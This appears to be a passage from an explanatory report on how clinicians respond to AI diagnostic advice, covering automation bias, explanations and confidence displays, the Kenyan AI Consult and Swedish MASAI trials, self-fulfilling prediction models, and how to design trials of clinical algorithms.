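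Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing advice may still change it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain and then consulted GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who watched a white male actor play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who watched a Black female actor. The study used a single case on which the model did well, so it provides evidence about c but little about m.

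If the clinician goes first and the software receives her answer, the software's analysis may not be independent of hers. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of outputs from cases where the physician went first and cases where the model did. The model was supposed to list diagnoses independently, but its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software produce its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

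Having clinicians judge first is therefore safer when the algorithm is no better than they are, or when its errors are especially harmful. It may reduce accuracy somewhat when the algorithm is much better. It also takes longer, though only by about a minute per case in the Everett trial.

### Explanations and citations

Many designers hope that explanations will raise c and lower m, because a clinician who can see the reasoning should be able to reject it when it is bad. In an early test in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with advice from a systematically biased model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the model's output did not eliminate the effect.

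Later experiments suggest that explanations can make both right and wrong advice more persuasive. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average gain was about 3.3 points. If those two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any algorithm that is right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital could therefore see better results overall even as its staff found the algorithm's errors harder to catch.

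Xu and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern among 623 members of the public, who judged whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Explanations written by a language model raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Without an explanation, the prediction and its confidence level raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong.

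The same research, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included 153 primary care physicians, who named up to three possible diagnoses for each skin image. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, and that medical students deferred more. But even the physicians deferred more when they saw the advice first, especially if it came with a written explanation.

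The evidence that these physicians resisted wrong advice is weaker than it seems, because they rarely had a right diagnosis to abandon. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and each physician saw an average of about 2.5 wrong predictions. If their accuracy on those images was typical, the 153 physicians had about 44 chances in total to abandon a right first diagnosis, or roughly 11 for each of the four kinds of explanation tested. These are too few chances to establish that m was low.

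Explanations didn't clearly help the physicians either. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), they improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Written explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, which could matter if it leads doctors to seek help with the cases they are likely to get wrong.

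Citations look more trustworthy because a clinician can check them. In the CORA study, physicians rated whether each displayed passage supported the answer, and their responses differed sharply depending on that rating:

| Physician's view of the sources | c | m |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 0.77 (93 of 121) | 0.65 (15 of 23) |
| None supports the answer | 0.34 (17 of 50) | 0.08 (2 of 25) |

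Physicians were good at rejecting a wrong answer when its sources looked irrelevant. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they usually abandoned their own correct answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even though it doesn't establish the answer. They didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the figures can't show that citations caused the difference. Some physicians may have found a source convincing because they already doubted their own answer.

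### Displayed confidence

A confidence score could in principle help clinicians separate good advice from bad, if it were lower when the algorithm was wrong and clinicians took notice of it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 student and qualified radiographers heat maps of X-rays, followed by the software's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The software had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the software was wrong, so displaying a percentage evidently didn't protect the radiographers from the software's mistakes.

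A second trial from Pakistan had better results with accuracy ratings from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 AI-trained physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, then saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light beside each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings.

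Diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) in the group that had the general accuracy figure and the traffic light. The trial tested the two together, so it can't show which one helped. The inserted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to recognise. If several models make the same natural mistake, the light could be green when the advice is wrong, and a clinician who had learned to trust it might be worse off than with no light.

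A hospital can check this before buying such a feature. It needs the rating for every case in its accuracy test so that it can count how many wrong recommendations received a high rating. If many did, the feature will probably raise m in those cases.

### Showing advice only in some cases

Hiding advice makes sense for groups of cases where mC would exceed cB. A low confidence score is not enough to identify these groups, because advice that looks weak isn't necessarily harmful. In the CORA study, answers that had no source the physician considered supportive corrected 17 decisions and spoiled 2. Hiding those answers would have lost a net 15 right decisions, because physicians were already rejecting most of the wrong answers. Most of the harm came from answers with sources that physicians considered supportive, which also produced 93 corrections.

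With image software, hiding a prompt can act as advice. The mammography product in the 2026 pilot study displayed only areas that scored 10 or more out of 100. If a supplier raised that threshold, readers would have fewer prompts to check, but they might be reassured when a low-scoring cancer had no prompt. Lowering the threshold would add prompts and slow reading. Median reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

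When there are no findings to display, the screen should therefore show whether the software found nothing or did not assess the case. Otherwise, staff can easily assume the software found nothing when, for instance, the scan was too blurred for it to analyse.

### Training and warnings

The trial with flawed ChatGPT advice shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of training. To find out how much the training helps, researchers would have to randomise physicians to receive it or not, then give both groups the same mix of right and wrong recommendations.

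Simple warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI system. Warnings about AI error made people less likely to adopt the system's bias. The task was invented to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, so it is uncertain how well the finding would carry over to doctors.

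The content of practice sessions could also matter. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten cases in which every suggestion was right, which may have taught them to trust the system. A hospital could instead include real errors from its own accuracy test and show staff which kinds of patient the software gets wrong. Staff who know that the software often misses a certain kind of tumour have a reason to look for it themselves without distrusting the rest of its advice. This training would be more specific than a general warning, but none of these experiments tested it.

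Physicians' general attitudes towards AI seem to be a poor guide to who needs training. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither these attitudes nor the system's perceived reliability measurably affected how often physicians gave the drug.

### Whether simulated errors exaggerate the problem

In many of these experiments, the advice is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set in the Dratsch experiment, half of the recommendations in one group of the first ChatGPT trial, and just over half in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals for further research and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

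This objection is right about total harm. The loss of accuracy is mC, and researchers make C artificially large when they insert errors. In the first ChatGPT trial, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 29 to 37 points in the cases where it appeared. If 5% of recommendations were flawed instead of half, and physicians were just as easy to mislead, the overall loss would be about 1.5 to 2 points.

Estimates of m are less sensitive to this problem, because m doesn't depend directly on how often the advice is wrong. Studies of software that made its own mistakes still found substantial rates:

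| Study | Origin of the wrong advice | m |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | Invented | Up to 0.75 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | Invented | Up to 0.45 |
| First ChatGPT trial in Pakistan | Inserted by researchers | Up to about 0.4 |
| Mammography pilot, missed cancers | Commercial software | About 0.45 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Natural errors | 0.35 |
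| Barrett's oesophagus study | Natural errors | 0.29 |

The highest figure comes from invented advice, but the others are fairly close together. Until a clinic has its own figure, an m of 0.3 to 0.45 is a reasonable assumption for qualified clinicians, and a higher value would be prudent for beginners.

Artificial experiments could also make m too low, because participants who see many errors may become suspicious, while people who use very accurate software every day may stop checking it. They could instead make m too high, because participants know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes, and they can't examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for another test. Since the bias could go either way, it isn't safe to correct published rates downwards just because they came from a simulation.

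Software can bring a large benefit even when m is high. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with software. They confirmed a diagnosis that was already right in 82.2% of these and changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 9.1%, and more diagnoses improved than got worse. When software is right this often, there are few C cases in which it can do damage.

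### Estimating c and m in a clinic

A clinic can copy the method of Chanda and colleagues with cases from its own silent-mode test:

1. Choose past cases whose right answers are known. Include enough that the algorithm got wrong, and use its actual output.
2. Ask each clinician to decide without the advice and record the answer. Then show the advice on the screen that staff will use, and record the final decision. Don't reveal the right answers until the end, because feedback could change how clinicians respond to later cases.
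3. Calculate c from the cases where the algorithm was right and the clinician's first answer was wrong. Calculate m from those where the algorithm was wrong and the first answer was right.
4. Put these rates into the formula together with values of B and C from ordinary, unselected patients.

Suppose a clinic picks 60 cases, 40 that the algorithm gets right and 20 that it gets wrong, and 12 clinicians each judge all 60. That makes 480 decisions with right advice and 240 with wrong advice. If clinicians alone are right 75% of the time in both groups, right advice could correct 120 wrong decisions and wrong advice could reverse 180 right ones. If the clinicians correct 72 of the 120 and abandon 54 of the 180, c is 0.60 and m is 0.30.

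Accuracy in this exercise rises by only 2.5 points because the clinic deliberately included so many errors. Suppose that in ordinary use the algorithm is right 88% of the time and its errors are independent of the clinicians' errors. B is then 22% and C is 9%, and the expected gain is 0.60 × 22 − 0.30 × 9, or 10.5 points. If clinicians open the advice in only half of their cases, the expected gain is about 5 points.

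Deliberately selecting cases with wrong advice greatly reduces the number of decisions needed. In the CORA study, only 48 of 736 decisions could be used to calculate m. At that rate, a clinic would need about 1,300 decisions to estimate an m of 0.35 to within 10 percentage points. The 180 relevant decisions in the example give a margin of about 7 points, or somewhat more if clinicians differ widely. However, participants may notice the frequent errors and become warier than they would be at work. Including more cases with right advice makes this less likely.

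The method needs a change if the advice will be on the screen from the start, because asking for a first answer may itself alter how clinicians respond. The clinic can then randomly assign each clinician to see the advice in some cases but not in others. The formula for m from the Dratsch experiment applies to the cases with wrong advice, and the matching formula applies to those with right advice:

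**c = (accuracy with right advice − unaided accuracy)/(1 − unaided accuracy)**

In each formula, unaided accuracy should be measured on the same kind of cases as aided accuracy, since patients whom the algorithm gets wrong may also be harder for clinicians. These estimates need more cases than the direct count because changes in opposite directions offset each other.

Few small practices have enough clinicians to measure these responses alone, but they could pool their results. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 primary care physicians across Denmark, who made decisions about urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Practices that use the same software could likewise share a set of written cases and combine their results into one estimate.

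A clinic should keep results for beginners and experienced staff separate if there are enough people in each group. At least some sessions should take place at the end of a shift, at the speed staff normally work. A rate measured in a quiet room when clinicians have time to spare may not hold when they have the least time to question the advice or even open it.

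## Testing the effect on patients

A clinic that has measured c and m can predict how many more of its decisions will be right. Patients benefit only if a corrected decision changes their treatment and the new treatment works better than the old one would have. Suppose advice corrects 50 decisions in every 1,000, half of those corrections change the treatment, and one in ten of the new treatments leads to a recovery that the old one would not have. That makes 2.5 more recoveries per 1,000 patients, and a study would need tens of thousands of patients to detect so small a difference.

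Many trials therefore measure an earlier, more common outcome. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of which would never have become cancer, and the trial did not measure cancers or deaths.

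Sometimes algorithmic input brings no clear gain even on written cases. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez also reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians had accurate advice available but benefited little from it. The later GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues did find a gain.

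### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice from a language model improves patients' health. The trial took place at 16 clinics in Penda Health's private network in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine provide the care. The software, AI Consult, sends GPT-4o what the officer types into the patient's record and returns suggestions with a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a critical concern. Officers can accept, change or ignore the advice.

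The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the software, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event. The main analysis left out 344 patients, mostly because they had seen more than one officer.

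| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| New hypertension patients who started treatment | 17% | 24% |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the software, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. No other difference in the table was statistically significant either.

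Reviewers graded the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better grade for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were each about 1.7 times as high with the software. But officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so reviewers were partly grading GPT-4o's output. The antibiotic and hypertension figures describe what patients received, and they hardly differed between the groups.

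A small benefit is still possible. The researchers' model estimates the average effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, so with five fewer failures per 1,000, Penda would pay about $8 in fees for each failure avoided. Software this cheap could be worth using even if its effect is too small for a trial of this size to confirm. Penda already ran regular audits and gave its officers feedback, which probably left less to improve than at most clinics.

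### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the group without the software, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the group with it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A likely reason is that the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the software and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

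An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1, sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3%) | 12 failures in 300 (4%) |
| Clinic 2, healthier patients | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) | 7 failures in 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 failures in 1,000 (2.5%) | 19 failures in 1,000 (1.9%) |

The software lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the combined rate is higher with the software because most patients who received it attended the clinic where failure is more common. Adjusting for clinic compares patients with others at the same clinic. Confirming that this reversal happened in Kenya would require the number of failures with and without the software at each clinic.

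Officers who saw unusually many patients could also have influenced the raw rates, since one with a high failure rate would add many failures to one group. Chance differences of this kind are more likely when a trial randomises 103 officers rather than 9,691 patients, so the adjusted result is the better guide. Researchers planning a similar trial could avoid much of the problem by randomising officers separately within each clinic.

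### What officers did with red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Because the advice was usually good, the officer should probably have followed more of it in most of these cases. Patients may therefore have missed some of its benefit.

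The 42 pieces of bad advice still matter. In the earlier study described below, 35% to 45% of visits with the software began with a red output. If 35% of the trial's visits had one red alert each, bad advice would have appeared in about 15 visits per 1,000, not far below the rate of treatment failure. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the software, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

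### The earlier study at the same clinics

Penda had already evaluated the software with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the software. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group and 4.3% in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

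Both studies found better notes and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. The earlier study's biggest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors, is the kind that depends most on what the clinician writes down.

The size of the effect on errors helps explain why patients' results barely changed. Korom and colleagues report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 72 per 1,000. If that is a 13% reduction, reviewers must have found treatment errors in about 550 of every 1,000 visits without the software. Only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure in the later trial. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, fewer than 4% of errors would have led to one. Avoiding 72 typical errors would then prevent at most about 2.6 failures per 1,000 patients. This is a rough estimate because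 the studies defined errors and failures differently. But an effect of that size would be too small to detect in a trial designed to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10.

Differences in how Penda introduced the software may also matter. In the earlier study, the effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the software, whereas the trial added no incentives. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used a version of AI Consult before the trial. If they had learned from it, they would have given better care than officers who had never used it, which would shrink the measured effect.

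### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) followed patients for much longer. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher, and radiologists were supposed to look at the marks only after reading the images on their own. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

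| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI-supported group, and the false-positive rate did not rise significantly. This figure measures readings rather than hours, so the time saved could differ somewhat.

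The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. They include cancers that screening missed and others that grew quickly afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the top of the confidence interval is just below that limit. The confidence interval also includes 1, meaning no difference, so the trial did not show that the software lowers the rate.

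The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Ordinary screening may have found many of the other 65 at the next round, in which case earlier treatment might help. Some may never have caused symptoms, and finding those exposes women to treatment they don't need.

Sensitivity can't separate these possibilities. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so a harmless cancer found at screening raises it as much as a dangerous one.

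The kinds of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. The AI-supported group had more small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes this pattern as a sign of real benefit. But screening that picked up harmless disease would also be expected to find more small cancers that haven't spread. Comparing the cancers found in later rounds would help distinguish these explanations, because earlier detection should leave fewer to find. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

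The trial provides good evidence that this way of dividing the work is acceptable for a screening programme short of radiologists. It tested the scores, the marks and the instructions together, with one supplier's mammography machines and mostly experienced radiologists. A programme that used only the scores to cut second readings could get a different result.

### Predictions that treatment makes come true

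Checking whether an algorithm's predictions remain accurate after launch can't safely replace a trial when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prediction, because the predictions can stay accurate while patients are harmed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it limits treatment to those with the longest predicted survival, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

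Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours, but raises six-month survival with fast-growing ones from 20% to 40%. The model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will survive six months and that the others will not.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment follows the model |
|---|---|---|
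| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors whom the model predicted to survive | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Deaths that the model predicted | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, AUROC is the average of the two percentages above it, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the preprint of their paper. The model looks more accurate than before even though twenty more patients die.

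Checking calibration would give some warning. If the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, its estimate would now be too high, since only 20% survive. But if the hospital retrained the model on its new records, the model would learn the 20% figure and appear well calibrated again. Anyone reading the records would see that patients with a poor outlook did as badly as expected.

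A model that helps patients can look worse for the same reason. Suppose that, without treatment, 100 high-risk patients each have a 40% chance of a heart attack and 100 low-risk patients each have a 10% chance. If doctors use a model to identify the high-risk patients and give them a drug that halves their risk, 20 patients avoid a heart attack, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by AUROC might withdraw it.

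van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUROC indicate harm, but only for a simple case in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. When treatment already varied from patient to patient, as it does in most hospitals, those results don't apply directly.

This problem occurs in intensive care. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction, even if the patient would have recovered. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. If a hospital refuses ECMO to everyone whose predicted survival is below 10%, it will not notice when better technology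 gives some of those patients a good chance. A hospital can find out whether such predictions are wrong only if it still treats some patients with poor predictions.

### Whom to randomise

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the outcomes of patients treated with and without the algorithm, provided the groups are assigned at random. They can randomise patients, individual decisions, clinicians or whole clinics.

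Randomising patients gives the most precise estimate of an effect for a given number of people. It suited MASAI because a computer could assign each examination to a reading method after the woman had left. Randomising patients is harder when the same clinician would have to use advice for one patient and forget it for the next, which is why Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers instead.

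Randomising clinicians rather than patients requires a larger sample, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. The Kenyan trial was designed for about 90 patients per officer, and 1.5 times as many patients in total as randomising them individually would have required. Officers at the same clinic could also discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the software. Randomising whole clinics would reduce such mixing, but with only 16 clinics, a chance difference between them could easily obscure the effect.

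Whatever unit is randomised, researchers should analyse patients in the group they were assigned to. In MASAI, the software failed to process 342 examinations, which were then read in the ordinary way but still counted in the AI-supported group. Software will sometimes fail in ordinary use too, so excluding those women would have made the trial less realistic.

### Choosing a margin

A hospital that buys an algorithm to improve care needs a trial that can show improvement. If the purpose is to save staff time, it may be enough to show that patients' outcomes are not much worse. The non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that would still be acceptable, and researchers must choose it before they see the results.

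A margin stated as a percentage can look smaller or larger than it is. MASAI's 20% margin, applied to a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, allows about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the programme would do with the time it saves, and women invited for screening might reasonably choose a stricter limit than managers would.

The Kenyan trial had no such margin. The upper limit of its adjusted odds ratio was 1.08, which would have met a 20% margin, but a margin chosen afterwards could be set to fit any result. Agweyu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof that the software is equally safe.

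A carelessly run trial can also make non-inferiority too easy to show. If clinicians in the software group ignore the software and some in the comparison group use it, the two groups receive similar care and will probably have similar results. A report of non-inferiority should therefore state how often clinicians used the software.

### How many patients, and for how long

The number of patients needed rises steeply as the expected effect shrinks. The target for the Kenyan trial was 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. With similar assumptions about clustering and patients lost to follow-up, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000.

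Researchers can reduce these numbers by combining several outcomes, as the Kenyan trial did. But a returning cough and a death then each count as one treatment failure, so the total could improve while the most serious outcomes got worse. Reporting each outcome separately lets readers check for this.

Follow-up has to last long enough for the decision to have its effect. Fourteen days is reasonable for an infection but far too short to show whether better treatment of high blood pressure prevents strokes. Follow-up in MASAI had to last at least two years because an interval cancer can appear at any time before the next screening round. A hospital with only short-term data could still check them for immediate harm, such as wrong prescriptions, while it waits for longer-term data.

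### Allowing for repeated exposure

Clinicians may respond differently to the hundredth piece of advice than to the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for doctors' accuracy after six months:

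| Doctors' experience with the software | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 86% |
| Have used it for six months | 83% |
| Used it for six months, then lost access | 77% |

The immediate effect is the 6-point gain on first use. The habituation effect is the 3-point loss with continued use, perhaps because doctors have stopped checking the advice or begun to ignore it. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 3 points over doctors who never had the software. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have lost access and those who never had it, here a loss of 3 points.

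A one-week trial would show twice the long-term benefit, and a trial that compared only the first and third rows would miss the loss of skill, which would matter whenever the software was unavailable. Sánchez cites one study in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. The study compared periods before and after the software arrived, so something else may have caused the fall, but it is large enough to justify a randomised test.

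Trials that randomise each decision separately are especially likely to misestimate the software's effect. A doctor who has the software for half of her patients applies what she learns from it to the other half, so the comparison group no longer shows how she would work without it. She also gets used to the software more slowly than if she had it for every patient. MASAI's radiologists worked in both groups, rolling a dice before each session to decide which examinations they would read. If working with the software changed how they read without it, the trial may have overestimated or underestimated the benefit.

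To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some clinicians always have the software, some never do, and the rest either gain or lose access at staggered times. Researchers can then compare new users, long-term users, former users and clinicians who have never used it, all at the same moment. But this leaves fewer clinicians in the main comparison, between those who always have the software and those who never do. With only a few dozen clinicians, a hospital would probably do better to give half of them the software throughout and run the trial for as long as it can.

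### When one hospital is too small for a trial

Few hospitals can enrol 36,000 patients, but hospitals that buy the same product could combine their results. Comparing results before and after launch is risky because staffing, the mix of patients and other treatments change too. A hospital that plans to introduce the software ward by ward can randomise the order, so that wards still waiting serve as a comparison group at little extra cost.

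Managers should agree on the main outcome and the acceptable margin with the other hospitals before the first ward starts. They should also record which clinicians have used the software before, which version each ward receives and how often staff open the advice. Without these records, they can't tell whether a disappointing result means that the advice was poor, that staff ignored it, or that clinicians in the comparison group had already learned from using the software.

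## Deciding whether to delegate or only to take advice

Neither the Kenyan trial nor MASAI had a group of patients for whom the algorithm decided alone. Trials like these can show that advice helps clinicians, but not whether patients still need a clinician to review every case. A hospital can keep a clinician in charge of every decision, let the algorithm decide all cases of a certain kind, or let it decide only the cases it handles most reliably. A clinician who reviews the algorithm's decisions can catch its errors, but reviewing takes time and she might overrule a right answer.

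### What the pooled studies found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, pooled 370 results from medicine and other fields for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare experiments with different kinds of score.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
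|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments they cite, the software was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, which was less than the software alone.

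The formula cB − mC suggests that the results also differ because people have more right answers to reject when the software is much more accurate than they are. Suppose people responded to advice the same way in both tasks, with c at 0.5 and m at 0.2, and that errors were independent. With the software, they would be right about 84% of the time on birds, better than either alone, and 68% on hotel reviews, worse than the software alone. The same pattern would therefore appear even if people judged advice no better in one task than in the other. But the actual result for birds was 90%, so people probably did judge the advice better there too.

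Results varied greatly between the experiments behind these averages, many participants were not clinicians, and the search for studies ended in June 2023. The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or image (g = 0.19, though this could be chance). Drafting a letter may therefore suit joint work better than deciding whether to recall a patient.

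*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found across 52 clinical studies that AI helped clinicians, juniors more than seniors, but that the pair rarely achieved its full potential. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians did seven percentage points better on average with AI than without it, but that fewer than half of the pairs beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians using language models did not always outperform the models alone.

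Adding a clinician does not always reduce accuracy. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a Stanford-led trial on deciding what to do once the diagnosis is known. The trial compared 46 doctors who had a chatbot, 46 who had only conventional references, and the chatbot alone. Doctors with the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, and both did better than doctors without it. For such decisions, a hospital could keep the doctor for other reasons without losing accuracy, although the trial had only five cases.

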